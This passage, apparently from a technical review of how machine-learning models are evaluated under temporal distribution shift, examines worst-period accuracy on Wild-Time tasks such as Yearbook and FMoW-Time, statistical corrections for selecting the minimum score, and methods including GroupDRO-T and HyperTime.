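| Vision transformer | 8.0 to 10.1 | 70.7 | 20.3 | 73.7 | −5.9 |
| Frozen pretrained | 7.9 to 10.4 | 67.2 | 21.4 | 70.6 | −4.4 |

Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen pretrained ones lost more accuracy than the CNNs, although they decayed less over all cut-offs. Among models trained up to 1978, every family did better on later years than on 1978, probably because that year was hard to classify.

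The overall figures depend heavily on models with cut-offs early in the century. These models have more later years to be tested on, so if the table is complete, the first half of the cut-offs supplies three-quarters of the cells in the future score. Many of these models had little training data. Those trained only on 1905 scored between 45% and 51% on later years, which is no better than chance. Their in-distribution scores are all multiples of 10%, as they would be if five runs were each tested on just two held-out portraits. A model family still at chance at these cut-offs would show almost no decay, which may be part of why the frozen models look steadier overall.

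The same problem affects the paper's curves of accuracy against the gap between training and test. At a gap of zero, the convolutional networks start near 90%, well above the other families. Their accuracy then falls fastest, the curves cross, and at the longest gaps every model is close to chance. The crossing may come from a shortage of training examples as much as from the passage of time, so it may not mean that the best model for next year differs from the best for the distant future. Only the first 24 cut-offs, which end around 1930, have a test year 80 steps ahead, and Yao and colleagues left out the portraits from before 1930 because there were so few. Among models trained up to 1944, CNNs and ResNets still took the first six places on average accuracy over the following decades.

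The order of robustness also differs between the two text tasks. In predicting star ratings for Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language model, had the smallest increase in error of all 19 models. But in predicting the subject areas of research papers from 2000 to 2025, it lost 6.5 points of ROC-AUC, about twice as much as most of the others. Holzinger and Colletti did no significance tests and didn't match the model families for size, so they advise readers to rely on broad patterns instead of the ranks of single models.

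A worst-period score would have tested the claim that frozen models are steadier. Their smaller average decay could come from a small loss in every year, or from almost no loss in most years and near-chance accuracy in a few. The score would also have shown whether the convolutional networks keep their lead in the hardest years. The largest CNN trained on portraits up to 1944 averaged 80.2% on later ones, but it could still have scored close to 50% in several years.

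A worst-time score can be computed from the drift matrix. Taking the minimum over all later years would be unfair to early models, because the model trained up to 1905 is tested on 103 later years and the one trained up to 2012 on only one. Taking each model's lowest accuracy over the next ten years, as in Wild-Time's stream test, would be fairer, provided the evaluator first removed the years with very few portraits.

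## Is a low worst-time score due to the model, a hard period or chance?

A model can score low in its worst period because it didn't adapt to a change in the data, because examples from that period are hard for any model, or because the test sample happened to contain many examples that the model gets wrong. Retraining on newer data can fix only the first of these problems.

### How chance lowers the minimum

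The lowest of several noisy scores is on average lower than the lowest true score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in both of two periods, but its measured score in each is 78% or 82% with equal probability, depending on the sample. The minimum is 82% only if both samples are favourable, which happens one time in four, and 78% otherwise. Its average is 79%, one point below the true accuracy, although neither period's score is biased.

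The expected minimum falls as the number of periods grows. If all periods are equally hard and the noise follows a normal distribution, it is 0.6 standard errors below the true accuracy for two periods, 1.2 for five, 1.6 for twelve and 2.2 for 43.

Dividing the same data into shorter periods lowers the worst score for two reasons. There are more periods, and each has fewer examples. Suppose a company tests a model on 12,000 examples spread evenly over a year, and its true accuracy is 90% throughout. The expected worst score is about 89% by quarter, 88% by month and 85% by week. A company that switched from quarterly to weekly scores could easily mistake this difference for a decline in the model's accuracy.

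The table shows this calculation for ERM on five of the Wild-Time tasks. The expected gap is what chance alone would produce if every test period were equally hard.

| Task | Test periods | Examples per period | Expected gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 43 | about 310 to 590 | 4 | 16.4 |
| FMoW-Time | 5 | 3,850 to 15,959 | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| HuffPost | 3 | 3,890 to 11,721 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
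| arXiv | 6 | 99,739 to 223,602 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 2 | 57,490 and 67,417 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

One year's score on Yearbook has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all 43 years were equally hard, chance alone would put the worst year about 4 points below the average. ERM's worst year is 16.4 points below its average. Subtracting 4 from 16.4 would overcorrect for chance, because chance lowers the minimum most when all the years are equally hard. If one year's true accuracy were 65% and every other year's were 80%, that year would almost always have the lowest score, and the minimum would be a nearly unbiased estimate of its true accuracy.

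The calculation treats the test examples as independent, which probably understates the noise on Yearbook. The portraits come from 128 schools, and those from the same school share a photographer, a background and local fashions. If each year's 500 portraits came from five schools, and errors on portraits from the same school had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would rise from 1.8 to 4.4 points and the expected gap from about 4 to nearly 10. The five schools and the 0.05 correlation are hypothetical, but they illustrate how a year can score low because of which schools' yearbooks the dataset contains.

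Averaging over training runs doesn't remove the bias, since every run is tested on the same portraits. Training also adds noise, which a larger test set can't reduce. On MIMIC-Mortality, ERM's worst-time score has a standard deviation of 12.3 points across three runs, so the average of those runs has a standard error of about 7 points.

A model's accuracy also affects how steady it looks. At 94% accuracy, the standard error for 500 portraits is 1.1 points, and the expected gap over 43 years is about 2.3 points instead of 4. More accurate models therefore have smaller gaps partly because their scores are less noisy.

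### Checking whether periods differ at all

Researchers who compare a model's accuracy across groups of people have studied the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising such differences, including the largest absolute difference between any group and the average, which is close to the average-worst gap. In simulations of 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups.

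Their remedy uses the variance of the group scores, which has a simple correction:

True variance ≈ variance of the scores − average squared standard error

Suppose a model scores 78%, 82%, 79% and 81% in four quarters, with 500 examples in each. The variance of these scores is 3.33, and the average squared standard error is 3.20, so the scores vary about as much as they would by chance if the quarters were equally hard. This check can help a company avoid searching for the cause of a low score that is due to chance, but it doesn't estimate the worst quarter's accuracy.

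Evaluators usually calculate an uncertainty range for such a measure with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing new samples from the test data and recalculating the measure each time. Lum and colleagues show that this makes the bias worse, because the observed scores already contain one round of sampling noise and resampling adds another. In simulations with 100 equally accurate groups of 50 people, the ordinary 95% bootstrap range never included the true variance of zero in 1,000 trials. After correction for one round of noise, the range still included zero in 0% of trials, but after correction for both it did so in 99.7%. A bootstrap range for a worst-time score has the same weakness, because the minimum of each resample contains both rounds of noise.

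Correcting for both rounds of noise can reverse a conclusion. A model that predicts income from US census records seemed to correctly identify a larger share of high earners in some age and racial groups than in others. After the correction, the ranges for these differences included zero, so there may have been no real difference. The smallest of the eight age groups made up only 0.1% of the test data.

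### Intervals that allow for picking the worst

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. This guarantee fails if the evaluator calculates an ordinary interval for each of 43 years and reports only the one for the year with the lowest score, because a year is more likely to score lowest when chance has pushed its score below the true value.

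*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) covers the equivalent problem for the highest score, which becomes the problem of the lowest score when the signs are reversed. The simplest solution it describes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of periods. With 43 years, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.88%, which widens it from 1.96 to 3.25 standard errors on either side.

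For a single Yearbook model that scored 63.1% on 500 portraits in its worst year, the ordinary interval is 58.9% to 67.3%, and the corrected one is 56.1% to 70.1%. The top of the corrected interval is still more than 9 points below ERM's average of 79.5%, so sampling error in independent portraits can't explain the bad year. For arXiv's six large test years, the corrected interval extends only about 0.4 points on either side of the score.

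*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes a method similar to the Bonferroni correction that uses the distribution of the most extreme of n normal errors. For 43 independent years, its margin of error is 3.24 standard errors, almost as wide as Bonferroni's.

Both corrections widen the interval to account for all 43 years, including those so far above the minimum that they had no real chance of being the worst. Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, reserves most of the permitted 5% error for the periods near the minimum. In outline, it tests every possible set of true accuracies, and in each test it gives the clearly better periods such wide margins that they use up almost none of the 5%. The resulting interval is as wide as a full correction if all the periods are tied, and close to the ordinary interval if one is far below the rest. For a minimum, it also extends further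 upwards, towards the other periods, than downwards. The method works even when errors in different periods are correlated, as they would be if the same schools appeared year after year.

An older approach calculates the interval conditional on that period having come out lowest. Zrnic and Fithian note that such intervals can become extremely wide when several periods are nearly tied. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, shorten conditional intervals by adding randomness to the selection, and suggest the method for top-ranked models on leaderboards. Its drawback in a worst-time test would be that the evaluator sometimes reports a period with a low score that isn't the lowest.

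The evaluator must also decide which accuracy to estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the true value of the option that looked best from the value of the truly best option, and finds that the right correction depends on which one the decision-maker wants. A hospital investigating a bad March wants the model's true accuracy in March, while a regulator who wants to know how low accuracy fell in any month needs the true accuracy in the truly worst month, which may not be March. True accuracy in the month that looked worst can't be lower than in the truly worst month, so the observed minimum understates it by at least as much as it understates the true minimum. The zoom interval is valid for both.

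### Small periods

The easiest precaution is to require a minimum number of examples in each period. Even if a model is 80% accurate in every period, chance will usually put its worst-time score below its average. Keeping that expected gap below 1 percentage point takes about 2,200 examples per period with five periods and 7,700 with 43. Yearbook has about 500 a year. Merging years would put more examples in each period but could hide a single bad year.

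A rule that leaves out periods with little data may also remove those affected by a shock, because a shock can itself reduce the amount of data. An airport in April 2020 had few flights, so such a rule would drop the month in which a delay model most needed checking. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports a similar problem with groups of people. Evaluators tend to exclude small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", which hides the people in them. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a partial alternative, which is to compute lower limits on performance that hold for many groups at once. Its simplest version gave useless limits for all but the largest groups. Scaling each limit to the group's own uncertainty fixed this, but only for groups above a certain size.

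Another option is shrinkage, which keeps every period but moves its score towards the average, by more when the period is small. In its basic form:

Adjusted score = w × period score + (1 − w) × average

w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

Suppose the average is 80% and true accuracy varies between years with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the model scored 70% on 500 portraits from one year, that score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so w is 0.74 and the adjusted score is 72.6%. With only 100 portraits, the standard error would be about 4 points, w would be 0.36 and the adjusted score would be 76.4%. The adjustment makes a year with few portraits less likely to count as the worst merely because its score is noisy.

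Several recent papers develop this idea for groups of people. The structured regression paper reports usable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *SureMap* (2024) estimates the scores of all groups jointly and measures success by the average error over groups, so a method can improve on this measure while its estimate for the worst group gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) can shrink scores within a hierarchy, which for time could mean pulling each month's score towards the score for its year instead of the score for the whole test. It also recommends that evaluators choose the amount of shrinkage by testing the estimates on data held out for this purpose.

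Shrinkage is riskiest for the period that a worst-time score is meant to find. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024), a study of clinical trials, notes that shrinkage should be more biased for subgroups that truly differ from the average. If a hospital changed its diagnosis codes in one month and a model's true accuracy fell to 50%, a shrinkage method fitted to ordinary months would raise the estimate. Reporting the raw score next to the adjusted one keeps such a drop visible.

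### Training on the test years

Chance explains only a small part of the gaps in Wild-Time, so most of each gap must come from the model or the difficulty of the period. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues also trained ERM on a mixed split for each task. The mixed split includes the test periods, so a low score on it can't be due to unfamiliar data.

| Task | Standard: average | Standard: worst | Gap | Mixed: average | Mixed: worst | Gap |
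|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.50 | 63.09 | 16.4 | 94.57 | 78.57 | 16.0 |
| FMoW-Time | 54.07 | 46.00 | 8.1 | 57.80 | 52.00 | 5.8 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (ROC-AUC) | 72.89 | 65.80 | 7.1 | 91.00 | 88.67 | 2.3 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 61.33 | 59.46 | 1.9 | 57.18 | 54.84 | 2.3 |
| HuffPost | 70.42 | 68.71 | 1.7 | 78.11 | 76.87 | 1.2 |
| arXiv | 45.94 | 44.09 | 1.9 | 52.12 | 50.57 | 1.6 |

The Yearbook figures for the standard split come from the main results, not from the appendix table, which likely contains a copying error. Using the appendix scores, the gap under the standard split would be 12.4 points and would seem to grow under the mixed split.

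Yao and colleagues conclude from the large differences between the splits that harder test examples don't explain the drop from ID to OOD accuracy. For average accuracy, the results on five tasks mostly support this conclusion. The next table shows how much of the drop disappears when the model also trains on data from the test years.

| Task | Share of the average's drop | Share of the worst-time score's drop |
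|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 82% | 44% |
| FMoW-Time | 93% | 50% |
| MIMIC-Mortality | 101% | 91% |
| HuffPost | 86% | 76% |
| arXiv | 79% | 67% |

The argument is weaker for the worst-time score. On Yearbook, the mixed split raises the average by 15.1 points and the worst year by 15.5, so the gap between them hardly changes. At least 70% of the gap remains on FMoW-Time, HuffPost and arXiv, much as it did on the weather dataset that Wild-Time left out. Most of the gap closes only on MIMIC-Mortality. On the other datasets, a small gap in the standard test mainly means that the test periods were about equally hard, which depends on the data as much as on the model.

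On Yearbook, the worst year's error rate is higher relative to the average after mixed training. In the standard test, the error rate is 20.5% on average and 36.9% in the worst year, which is 1.8 times as high. After mixed training, the rates are 5.4% and 21.4%, so the worst year's is almost four times as high.

However, the worst year may differ between the two splits. Mixed training could have raised accuracy on the year that was worst in the standard test, leaving a different year with the lowest score. The similar gaps would then be a coincidence, and the first year's low score would have been due to the model. Yao and colleagues report only the averages and minimums for the mixed split, so their results can't rule this out.

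The mixed scores may also be too high. The test set contains every example from the test years, so if Yao and colleagues merged the usual 90% training share of each year, about nine in ten test examples were also in the training data. With the usual number of updates, the Yearbook model would have trained on each portrait about three times and could have memorised some of them. Testing only on the held-out tenth would avoid this, but it would leave about 49 portraits a year, so few that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 7 points.

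Memorisation can't explain the result on arXiv. The model there trains on at most about a fifth of the merged titles, mostly only once, yet 79% of the drop in its average disappears. On Yearbook, memorisation would tend to shrink the gap by raising accuracy in every year towards 100%, so the remaining 16 points are more surprising.

The mixed models also trained on more examples. The WILDS check on satellite images avoided this problem by keeping the total number of training examples constant.

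The results on MIMIC-Readmission contradict the general claim. Training on the later patients lowered the average score by 4.2 points and the worst block's score by 4.6. The standard test's average had a standard deviation of 3.45 points over three runs, so if the mixed model's scores varied as much, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that unfamiliar data caused the 11.7-point drop from the ID score on this task.

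A low accuracy here may mean that a model predicts readmission at the wrong rate, though the later patients may also be harder to predict. When Yao and colleagues cut the training share from 90% to 30%, the mixup and LISA methods both scored exactly 30.29% in their worse block, with no variation between runs. These models probably gave every patient in the block the same prediction. Giving everyone the opposite prediction would have scored 69.71%, which is higher than ERM's accuracy in either block of the main results (about 59% and 63%).

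### Comparing a model with a retrained one

Iovine and colleagues build the difficulty of each period into the score itself. They compare an old model's accuracy with that of the same method trained on the period being tested, which they call the oracle. If A(t, u) is the accuracy in period u of a model trained on period t, then:

Transfer ratio = A(t, u) / A(u, u)

A model that scores 72% in a year when a retrained one scores 80% has a transfer ratio of 0.90. Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, so an old model gets no extra credit for beating the oracle. They derive three measures:

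- The temporal adaptation score is the model's average accuracy over the next n periods divided by the oracles' average accuracy in those periods.
- The stability horizon is the largest number of periods h after training at which the transfer ratio is still at least a chosen threshold.
- The drift horizon is the number of periods until the accumulated change in accuracy passes a limit. Each period adds the absolute change in accuracy since training, minus a small tolerance, and the running total can't fall below zero.

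In their main example, they tested MoCo+SML on Yearbook. This pipeline learns image features without labels and updates a classifier as new portraits arrive. Around 1970, its ID accuracy was about 99% and its OOD accuracy about 77%, but its adaptation score was close to 90%. Dividing 77% by 0.90 gives an average of about 86% for the oracles. Of the 22-point drop, about 13 points would then come from harder portraits and 9 from the model's failure to adapt. Wild-Time's Yearbook training data also end in 1970. Yao and colleagues chose the split date with the largest ID-OOD gap, so they may have picked one just before the portraits became harder.

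The results for other methods suggest the opposite. A method's accuracy in the stretch of years with its lowest adaptation score is at least its lowest OOD accuracy. Dividing its lowest OOD accuracy by its lowest adaptation score therefore gives an approximate lower limit on the oracles' accuracy in those years, shown in the last column.

| Method | OOD average | OOD lowest | Adaptation average | Adaptation lowest | Oracle accuracy, at least |
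|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo+SML | 92.8 | 76.8 | 97.8 | 89.3 | 86 |
| SI | 90.9 | 73.3 | 96.2 | 75.8 | 97 |
| CORAL | 87.5 | 61.3 | 96.3 | 82.5 | 74 |
| EWC | 92.6 | 70.3 | 96.4 | 72.9 | 96 |
| ERM | 91.8 | 70.3 | 96.8 | 73.1 | 96 |
| A-GEM | 87.2 | 56.5 | 96.2 | 61.0 | 93 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.4 | 70.3 | 96.2 | 72.9 | 96 |

In the years when ERM adapted worst, retrained models scored at least about 96%. Those portraits weren't hard for a model trained on similar ones, so the old model caused the low score. The same is true for SI, EWC and fine-tuning, and nearly true for A-GEM. Difficulty may explain much of the drop in the MoCo+SML example, but it can't explain the worst adaptation scores of most methods in the same table.

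A high adaptation score doesn't mean that a model is accurate, because each method is compared with its own oracle, and a method that does badly even after retraining has a low standard to meet. CORAL's lowest OOD accuracy is 9 points below ERM's, but its lowest adaptation score is 9 points above ERM's. For someone choosing a model, CORAL's accuracy of 61.3% is more relevant than its adaptation score.

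The average adaptation scores also add little information on Yearbook. For all seven methods, they are within a point of average OOD accuracy divided by average ID accuracy.

The oracle's accuracy isn't the best achievable either, although Iovine and colleagues describe it that way. The ERM oracle trains on a single year, which on Yearbook means about 280 portraits for each year after 2005. Its accuracy may be low because it had few examples, and the method would then count the year as hard. If the oracle is tested only on the held-out tenth of a year, about 50 portraits, its score also has a standard error of about 4 points at 90% accuracy.

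Capping the ratio at 1 biases its average downward. If an old model is exactly as good as the oracle, noise might make the ratio 1.04 half the time and 0.96 the other half. The cap changes 1.04 to 1, so the average ratio is 0.98 and the model seems to have aged.

### The two horizons on satellite images

Iovine and colleagues calculated all three measures on FMoW-Time, with a stability threshold of 0.6 and a drift limit of 0.15 (15 percentage points). They followed each model for up to six years.

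| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) | Adaptation score (%) | Stability horizon (years) | Drift horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo+SML | 32.8 | 21.3 | 63.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| SI | 30.8 | 26.8 | 80.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| CORAL | 30.9 | 24.8 | 74.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| ERM | 31.9 | 25.7 | 74.6 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| A-GEM | 16.2 | 6.9 | 42.9 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 27.1 | 75.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |

MoCo+SML has the highest accuracy on familiar years (ID accuracy), but it keeps only 63% of the oracles' accuracy on later ones. The adaptation score and stability horizon both show this weakness, as does OOD accuracy, on which MoCo+SML ranks second to last. SI has the highest adaptation score, although fine-tuning is slightly more accurate on later images and has the longest stability horizon.

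The threshold of 0.6 is lenient, since a model counts as stable at 19% if an oracle scores 32%. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 as a possible threshold for a user who can accept a 10% loss, which would shorten the horizons.

The formula for the stability horizon also differs from the paper's description. The paper describes it as how long a model remains reliable before its performance drops below an acceptable level, but the formula takes the last period above the threshold, even if the model fell below it earlier. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a model's transfer ratios in the next six half-years are 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.60. The formula gives a stability horizon of five half-years, although the model fails in the second. Counting only up to the first failure gives one. Both methods give the same result for a steady decline, but for a seasonal model, bad seasons before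 the last good one don't affect the published formula's result.

The drift horizon uses the change in accuracy without dividing by the oracle's, so a harder period counts as drift even if the model has adapted perfectly. Because it uses the absolute change, an improvement also counts as drift. With a tolerance below 5 points, for example, a model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 50% in the first year after training exceeds the limit immediately.

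The drift horizon can also hide a large relative loss of accuracy in a weak model. A-GEM loses more than half of its accuracy on later images, but its drift horizon is 6.3 years, close to fine-tuning's 6.4. A-GEM starts at 16.2% accuracy, so it has few percentage points to lose.

Most of the drift horizons equal the cap of 7, which means that the model never passed the limit within six years. For fine-tuning, the values for ten training years are 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7, so only two of the ten models passed it. Iovine and colleagues interpret the average of 6.4 as significant drift after about six years, and suggest that the similar averages of most methods indicate a common limit. The averages are more likely similar because most values equal the cap. The horizon also involves no statistical test, and its limit is the same for a year with 1,500 images as for one with 15,000.

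Iovine and colleagues also support their case for difficulty with a map that places Yearbook portraits with similar features close together. The boys' and girls' portraits form separate clusters in 1955–1964 and overlap more in later decades. But overlap can also come from features that no longer separate the classes well, and a model trained on newer portraits might learn better ones. The mixed-split model's average of 94.6% on 1971–2013 suggests that this is true for most of those years.

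Yao and colleagues are therefore mostly right that difficulty doesn't explain the fall in the average, at least outside MIMIC-Readmission. Iovine and colleagues are also right that a drop in one period can have another cause. To tell which explanation fits Yearbook's worst year, we would need the accuracy of both the standard and the mixed model in that year, the number of portraits, and the schools they came from.

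## Does preparing for the worst past period help in the future?

Developers can't know before deployment which future period will be the worst, but they can find the worst period in the past data and prepare for it. One way is to change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that the model learns most from its hardest past period. In Wild-Time's results, this mostly lowered accuracy in the worst future period. Another way is to keep the objective the same and use the worst past period to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. This has helped in some tests, although much of the gain came from other changes to the procedure.

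### Training on the hardest window

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the training objective. Instead of the average loss that ordinary training (ERM) minimises, it minimises the loss in the worst group of training examples:

GroupDRO objective = max L_g

L_g is the average loss in group g, and the maximum is over all groups. In outline, training starts with equal weights for all groups and repeats three steps:

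1. Calculate each group's loss on a sample of its examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the losses.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.5 and 1.0. With η = 1, which is much larger than usual, one round changes their weights from 50% each to 38% and 62%. The model then learns more from the harder group until that group's loss falls below the other's, and the weights start to move back.

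Yao and colleagues adapted this method to time as GroupDRO-T, which uses overlapping windows of consecutive training periods as its groups. With T training periods and windows of length L, there are T − L + 1 windows. HuffPost has four training years, so a window length of two gives three groups: 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015.

The table compares worst-time scores from the full results in the appendix. The standard errors are based on the spread across each method's three training runs.

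| Task | ERM | GroupDRO-T | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 63.09 | 60.96 | −2.1 | 3.2 |
| FMoW-Time | 46.00 | 36.60 | −9.4 | 0.9 |
| MIMIC-Readmission | 59.46 | 54.69 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| MIMIC-Mortality (ROC-AUC) | 65.80 | 71.40 | +5.6 | 8.1 |
| HuffPost | 68.71 | 67.68 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| arXiv | 44.09 | 37.18 | −6.9 | 0.7 |

GroupDRO-T has a higher worst-time score than ERM only on MIMIC-Mortality, where the difference is smaller than its standard error. On FMoW-Time and arXiv, it scores lower than ERM by far more than chance would explain. On readmission, using GroupDRO-T's lower score from the main results, 53.12, would put it 6.3 points below ERM.

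Even if the gain on MIMIC-Mortality is real, preparing for the worst window may not have caused it. LISA, which blends training examples and doesn't use the windows, scored 71.14 on the same task. It is also unclear what the windows were. The appendix lists windows of three periods for both hospital tasks, but the hospital training data have only two periods, 2008–2010 and 2011–2013, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

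On FMoW-Time, the windows themselves may have done some of the damage. Yao and colleagues sample equally from every window, however many images it holds. If the windows follow their formula, the eleven training years give nine three-year windows, and 2012 appears in only one of them. That year supplies 28% of the examples in ordinary training but would supply only about 4% here, before GroupDRO-T changes any weights. The model would learn least from the images closest to the test. (The appendix lists three windows for this task instead of nine, so the true share may differ.)

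Non-overlapping windows should give 2012 a larger share, and they raised GroupDRO-T's worst-time score on FMoW-Time from 36.60 to 45.50, almost level with ERM. But they lowered its worst-time scores on the other five tasks, so overlap can't be the general explanation.

GroupDRO-T was also less accurate than ERM on held-out FMoW-Time images from the training years (46.6% versus 58.1%), so most of its deficit on this task was present before any temporal shift. It lost more accuracy than ERM when trained on less data. When Yao and colleagues cut the share of data used for training from 90% to 30%, GroupDRO-T's accuracy on held-out Yearbook portraits from the training years fell from 96.0% to 77.6%, while ERM's fell from 98.0% to 94.0%.

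### When the hardest past window is a useful guide

A low loss in every past window limits the loss on any mixture of those windows. If a model's expected loss is at most 0.4 on last winter's patients and at most 0.4 on last summer's, it is also at most 0.4 in a month when 70% of patients resemble the winter ones and 30% the summer ones. The loss may be much higher when a hospital introduces diagnosis codes that were not in any past window.

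Suppose an ordinary model is 92% accurate in summer and 80% in winter, and a model trained for the worst season is 89% accurate in summer and 86% in winter. If next winter resembles the last few, the second model will raise worst-season accuracy from 80% to 86% while lowering summer accuracy by 3 points. But if the hospital replaces its codes in May, the worst month may be May, and we can't tell from the winter scores which model will do better then.

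Preparing for the worst past period should therefore work best for a recurring season that the training data cover several times. The windows also have to be shorter than the seasonal cycle. A one-year window contains both winter and summer, so giving it extra weight can't make the model learn more from winter than from summer. Wild-Time's periods are too long to separate seasons, so GroupDRO-T's poor results on Wild-Time aren't evidence of how it would handle them.

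If the data follow a trend, the oldest window may have the highest loss because it differs most from the rest. GroupDRO would then give extra weight to the window that probably resembles the future least. A window can also be hard for any model, perhaps because its photographs are blurred. GroupDRO keeps raising that window's weight even when more training on it can't help, and accuracy in other periods may suffer.

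### Choosing settings with HyperTime

*HyperTime* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the worst past period to choose hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the lowest loss on validation data, held-out examples from the past. On one dataset, Zhang and colleagues found that combinations with nearly the same, very low validation loss could have quite different losses on later data, so a second criterion might help to choose between them.

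HyperTime divides the past data into K validation sets, or folds, in time order. For each combination of settings c, it calculates the average fold loss, L_avg(c), and the highest fold loss, L_worst(c). It then picks the combination with the lowest L_worst(c) among those whose L_avg(c) is at most (1 + κ) times the lowest average found. The experiments use κ = 1%. A search algorithm proposes combinations by changing the current one in a random direction, and it keeps the change if the new combination does better by these two criteria.

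Here are four hypothetical combinations:

| Combination | Average error (%) | Worst-fold error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10.00 | 16 |
| Q | 10.05 | 14 |
| R | 10.08 | 12 |
| S | 10.60 | 11 |

The lowest average is 10.00%, so the limit is 10.10%. P, Q and R qualify, and HyperTime picks R because its worst fold is the best of the three. Minimising only the average would select P, whose average is slightly lower than R's but whose worst fold is much worse. Minimising only the worst fold would select S, which improves on R's worst fold by one point but has an average above the limit.

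Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in table form:

- Electricity is a classification task with one year of training data and one year of test data, in two-month folds.
- Vessel Power asks for a ship's power use, with four years of training data in 12 folds and a test set in 7.
- Urban Temperature asks for daily maximum temperatures in simulated climate data, with 40 years for training and 35 for testing, in five-year folds.

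HyperTime had the lowest average and worst-fold test loss on all three datasets, ahead of the default settings and three tuning methods that minimise average validation loss. The gain was largest on Vessel Power, where HyperTime's average error was 11% lower than with the default settings and its worst-fold error was 28% lower. The three other tuning methods did worse than the defaults on that dataset, so tuning for past data can make a model worse on later data. On Urban Temperature, HyperTime's lead over the next-best method was only about 1% on both measures, well within the variation between runs.

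Zhang and colleagues also tuned neural networks for Wild-Time's six tasks, and HyperTime beat ERM on both scores in all six. The improvement in the worst-time score ranged from 0.6 points on HuffPost to 8.7 on Yearbook. The Yearbook test divided 43 years into nine folds. ERM scored 77.7% on average and 65.2% in the worst fold, ordinary tuning scored 83.9% and 73.1%, and HyperTime scored 84.6% and 73.9%. Ordinary tuning therefore achieved about 90% of HyperTime's improvement over ERM on each score. On the other five tasks, they compare HyperTime only with ERM, so we can't separate the effect of HyperTime's method from that of tuning in general.

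HyperTime also changes both the order of the folds and the objective. The table separates their effects by comparing the same search method with and without the worst-fold criterion. Lower is better in every column. The Electricity figures are 1 minus ROC-AUC, and the ship figures are root mean square errors.

| Folds | Objective | Electricity: average | Electricity: worst | Vessel Power: average | Vessel Power: worst |
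|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Average only | 0.1781 | 0.2274 | 1,476 | 2,404 |
| Shuffled | Average, then worst | 0.1825 | 0.2286 | 1,443 | 2,241 |
| In time order | Average only | 0.1689 | 0.2106 | 1,169 | 1,669 |
| In time order | Average, then worst | 0.1653 | 0.2112 | 1,109 | 1,397 |

Putting the folds in time order accounts for most of the improvement. On Vessel Power, the worst-fold error fell by 1,006 points, 735 from ordering the folds by time and 272 from the worst-fold criterion. On Electricity, adding the worst-fold criterion to time-ordered folds lowered the average loss by 2% but made the result on the worst test fold very slightly worse.

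The results with shuffled folds are expected, because shuffling gives every fold the same mix of dates. The worst fold is therefore worst mainly by chance and is a poor guide to any future period.

Zhang and colleagues also used HyperTime to tune LISA on Yearbook. Compared with ordinary tuning, this raised average accuracy from 84.2% to 85.1% and worst-fold accuracy from 65.8% to 71.9%. But HyperTime without LISA had a higher worst-fold accuracy, at 73.9%.

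### Should the average come first?

Zhang and colleagues tried three other ways of using the worst fold. One minimised only the worst fold's loss. Another reversed HyperTime's priorities, putting the worst fold's loss first and the average loss second. The third minimised a weighted sum of the two, with 99% of the weight on the average and 1% on the worst fold. They report that HyperTime did better than all three, and conclude that both losses matter but the average should have priority.

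The 99:1 sum isn't a close equivalent of a 1% tolerance, although they present it as one. In the sum, one point of average error counts as much as 99 points of worst-fold error, so the worst fold hardly matters. In the example above, the sum would select P, as the average alone would. They later tried weights of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the worst fold, and HyperTime still performed better. With a weight of 20%, the sum would select R in the example, as HyperTime does, so how much the two rules differ depends on the combinations available.

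These comparisons cover only the electricity and ship data, and two datasets are too few to establish a general rule. Zhang and colleagues plot the loss by fold but don't give overall figures, so it is hard to say how much worse the reversed order was.

Choosing by the worst fold alone makes it more likely that a combination of settings wins by luck, because one fold's loss is noisier than the average. If the K folds are equally large and their noise is independent, a single fold's loss has √K times the standard error of the average, or about 3.5 times with 12 folds. This is one reason for putting the average first, and it should apply elsewhere.

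The order could still be wrong for a developer who knows that a particular hard season will return. With its 1% tolerance, HyperTime would reject a combination with a 3% higher average loss, however much it improved the worst fold, even if that fold was the season the developer expects. A 1% tolerance can also be smaller than the noise. With an average error of 10% on 10,000 validation examples, the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points and the standard error is 0.3, although comparing combinations on the same examples reduces the noise somewhat.

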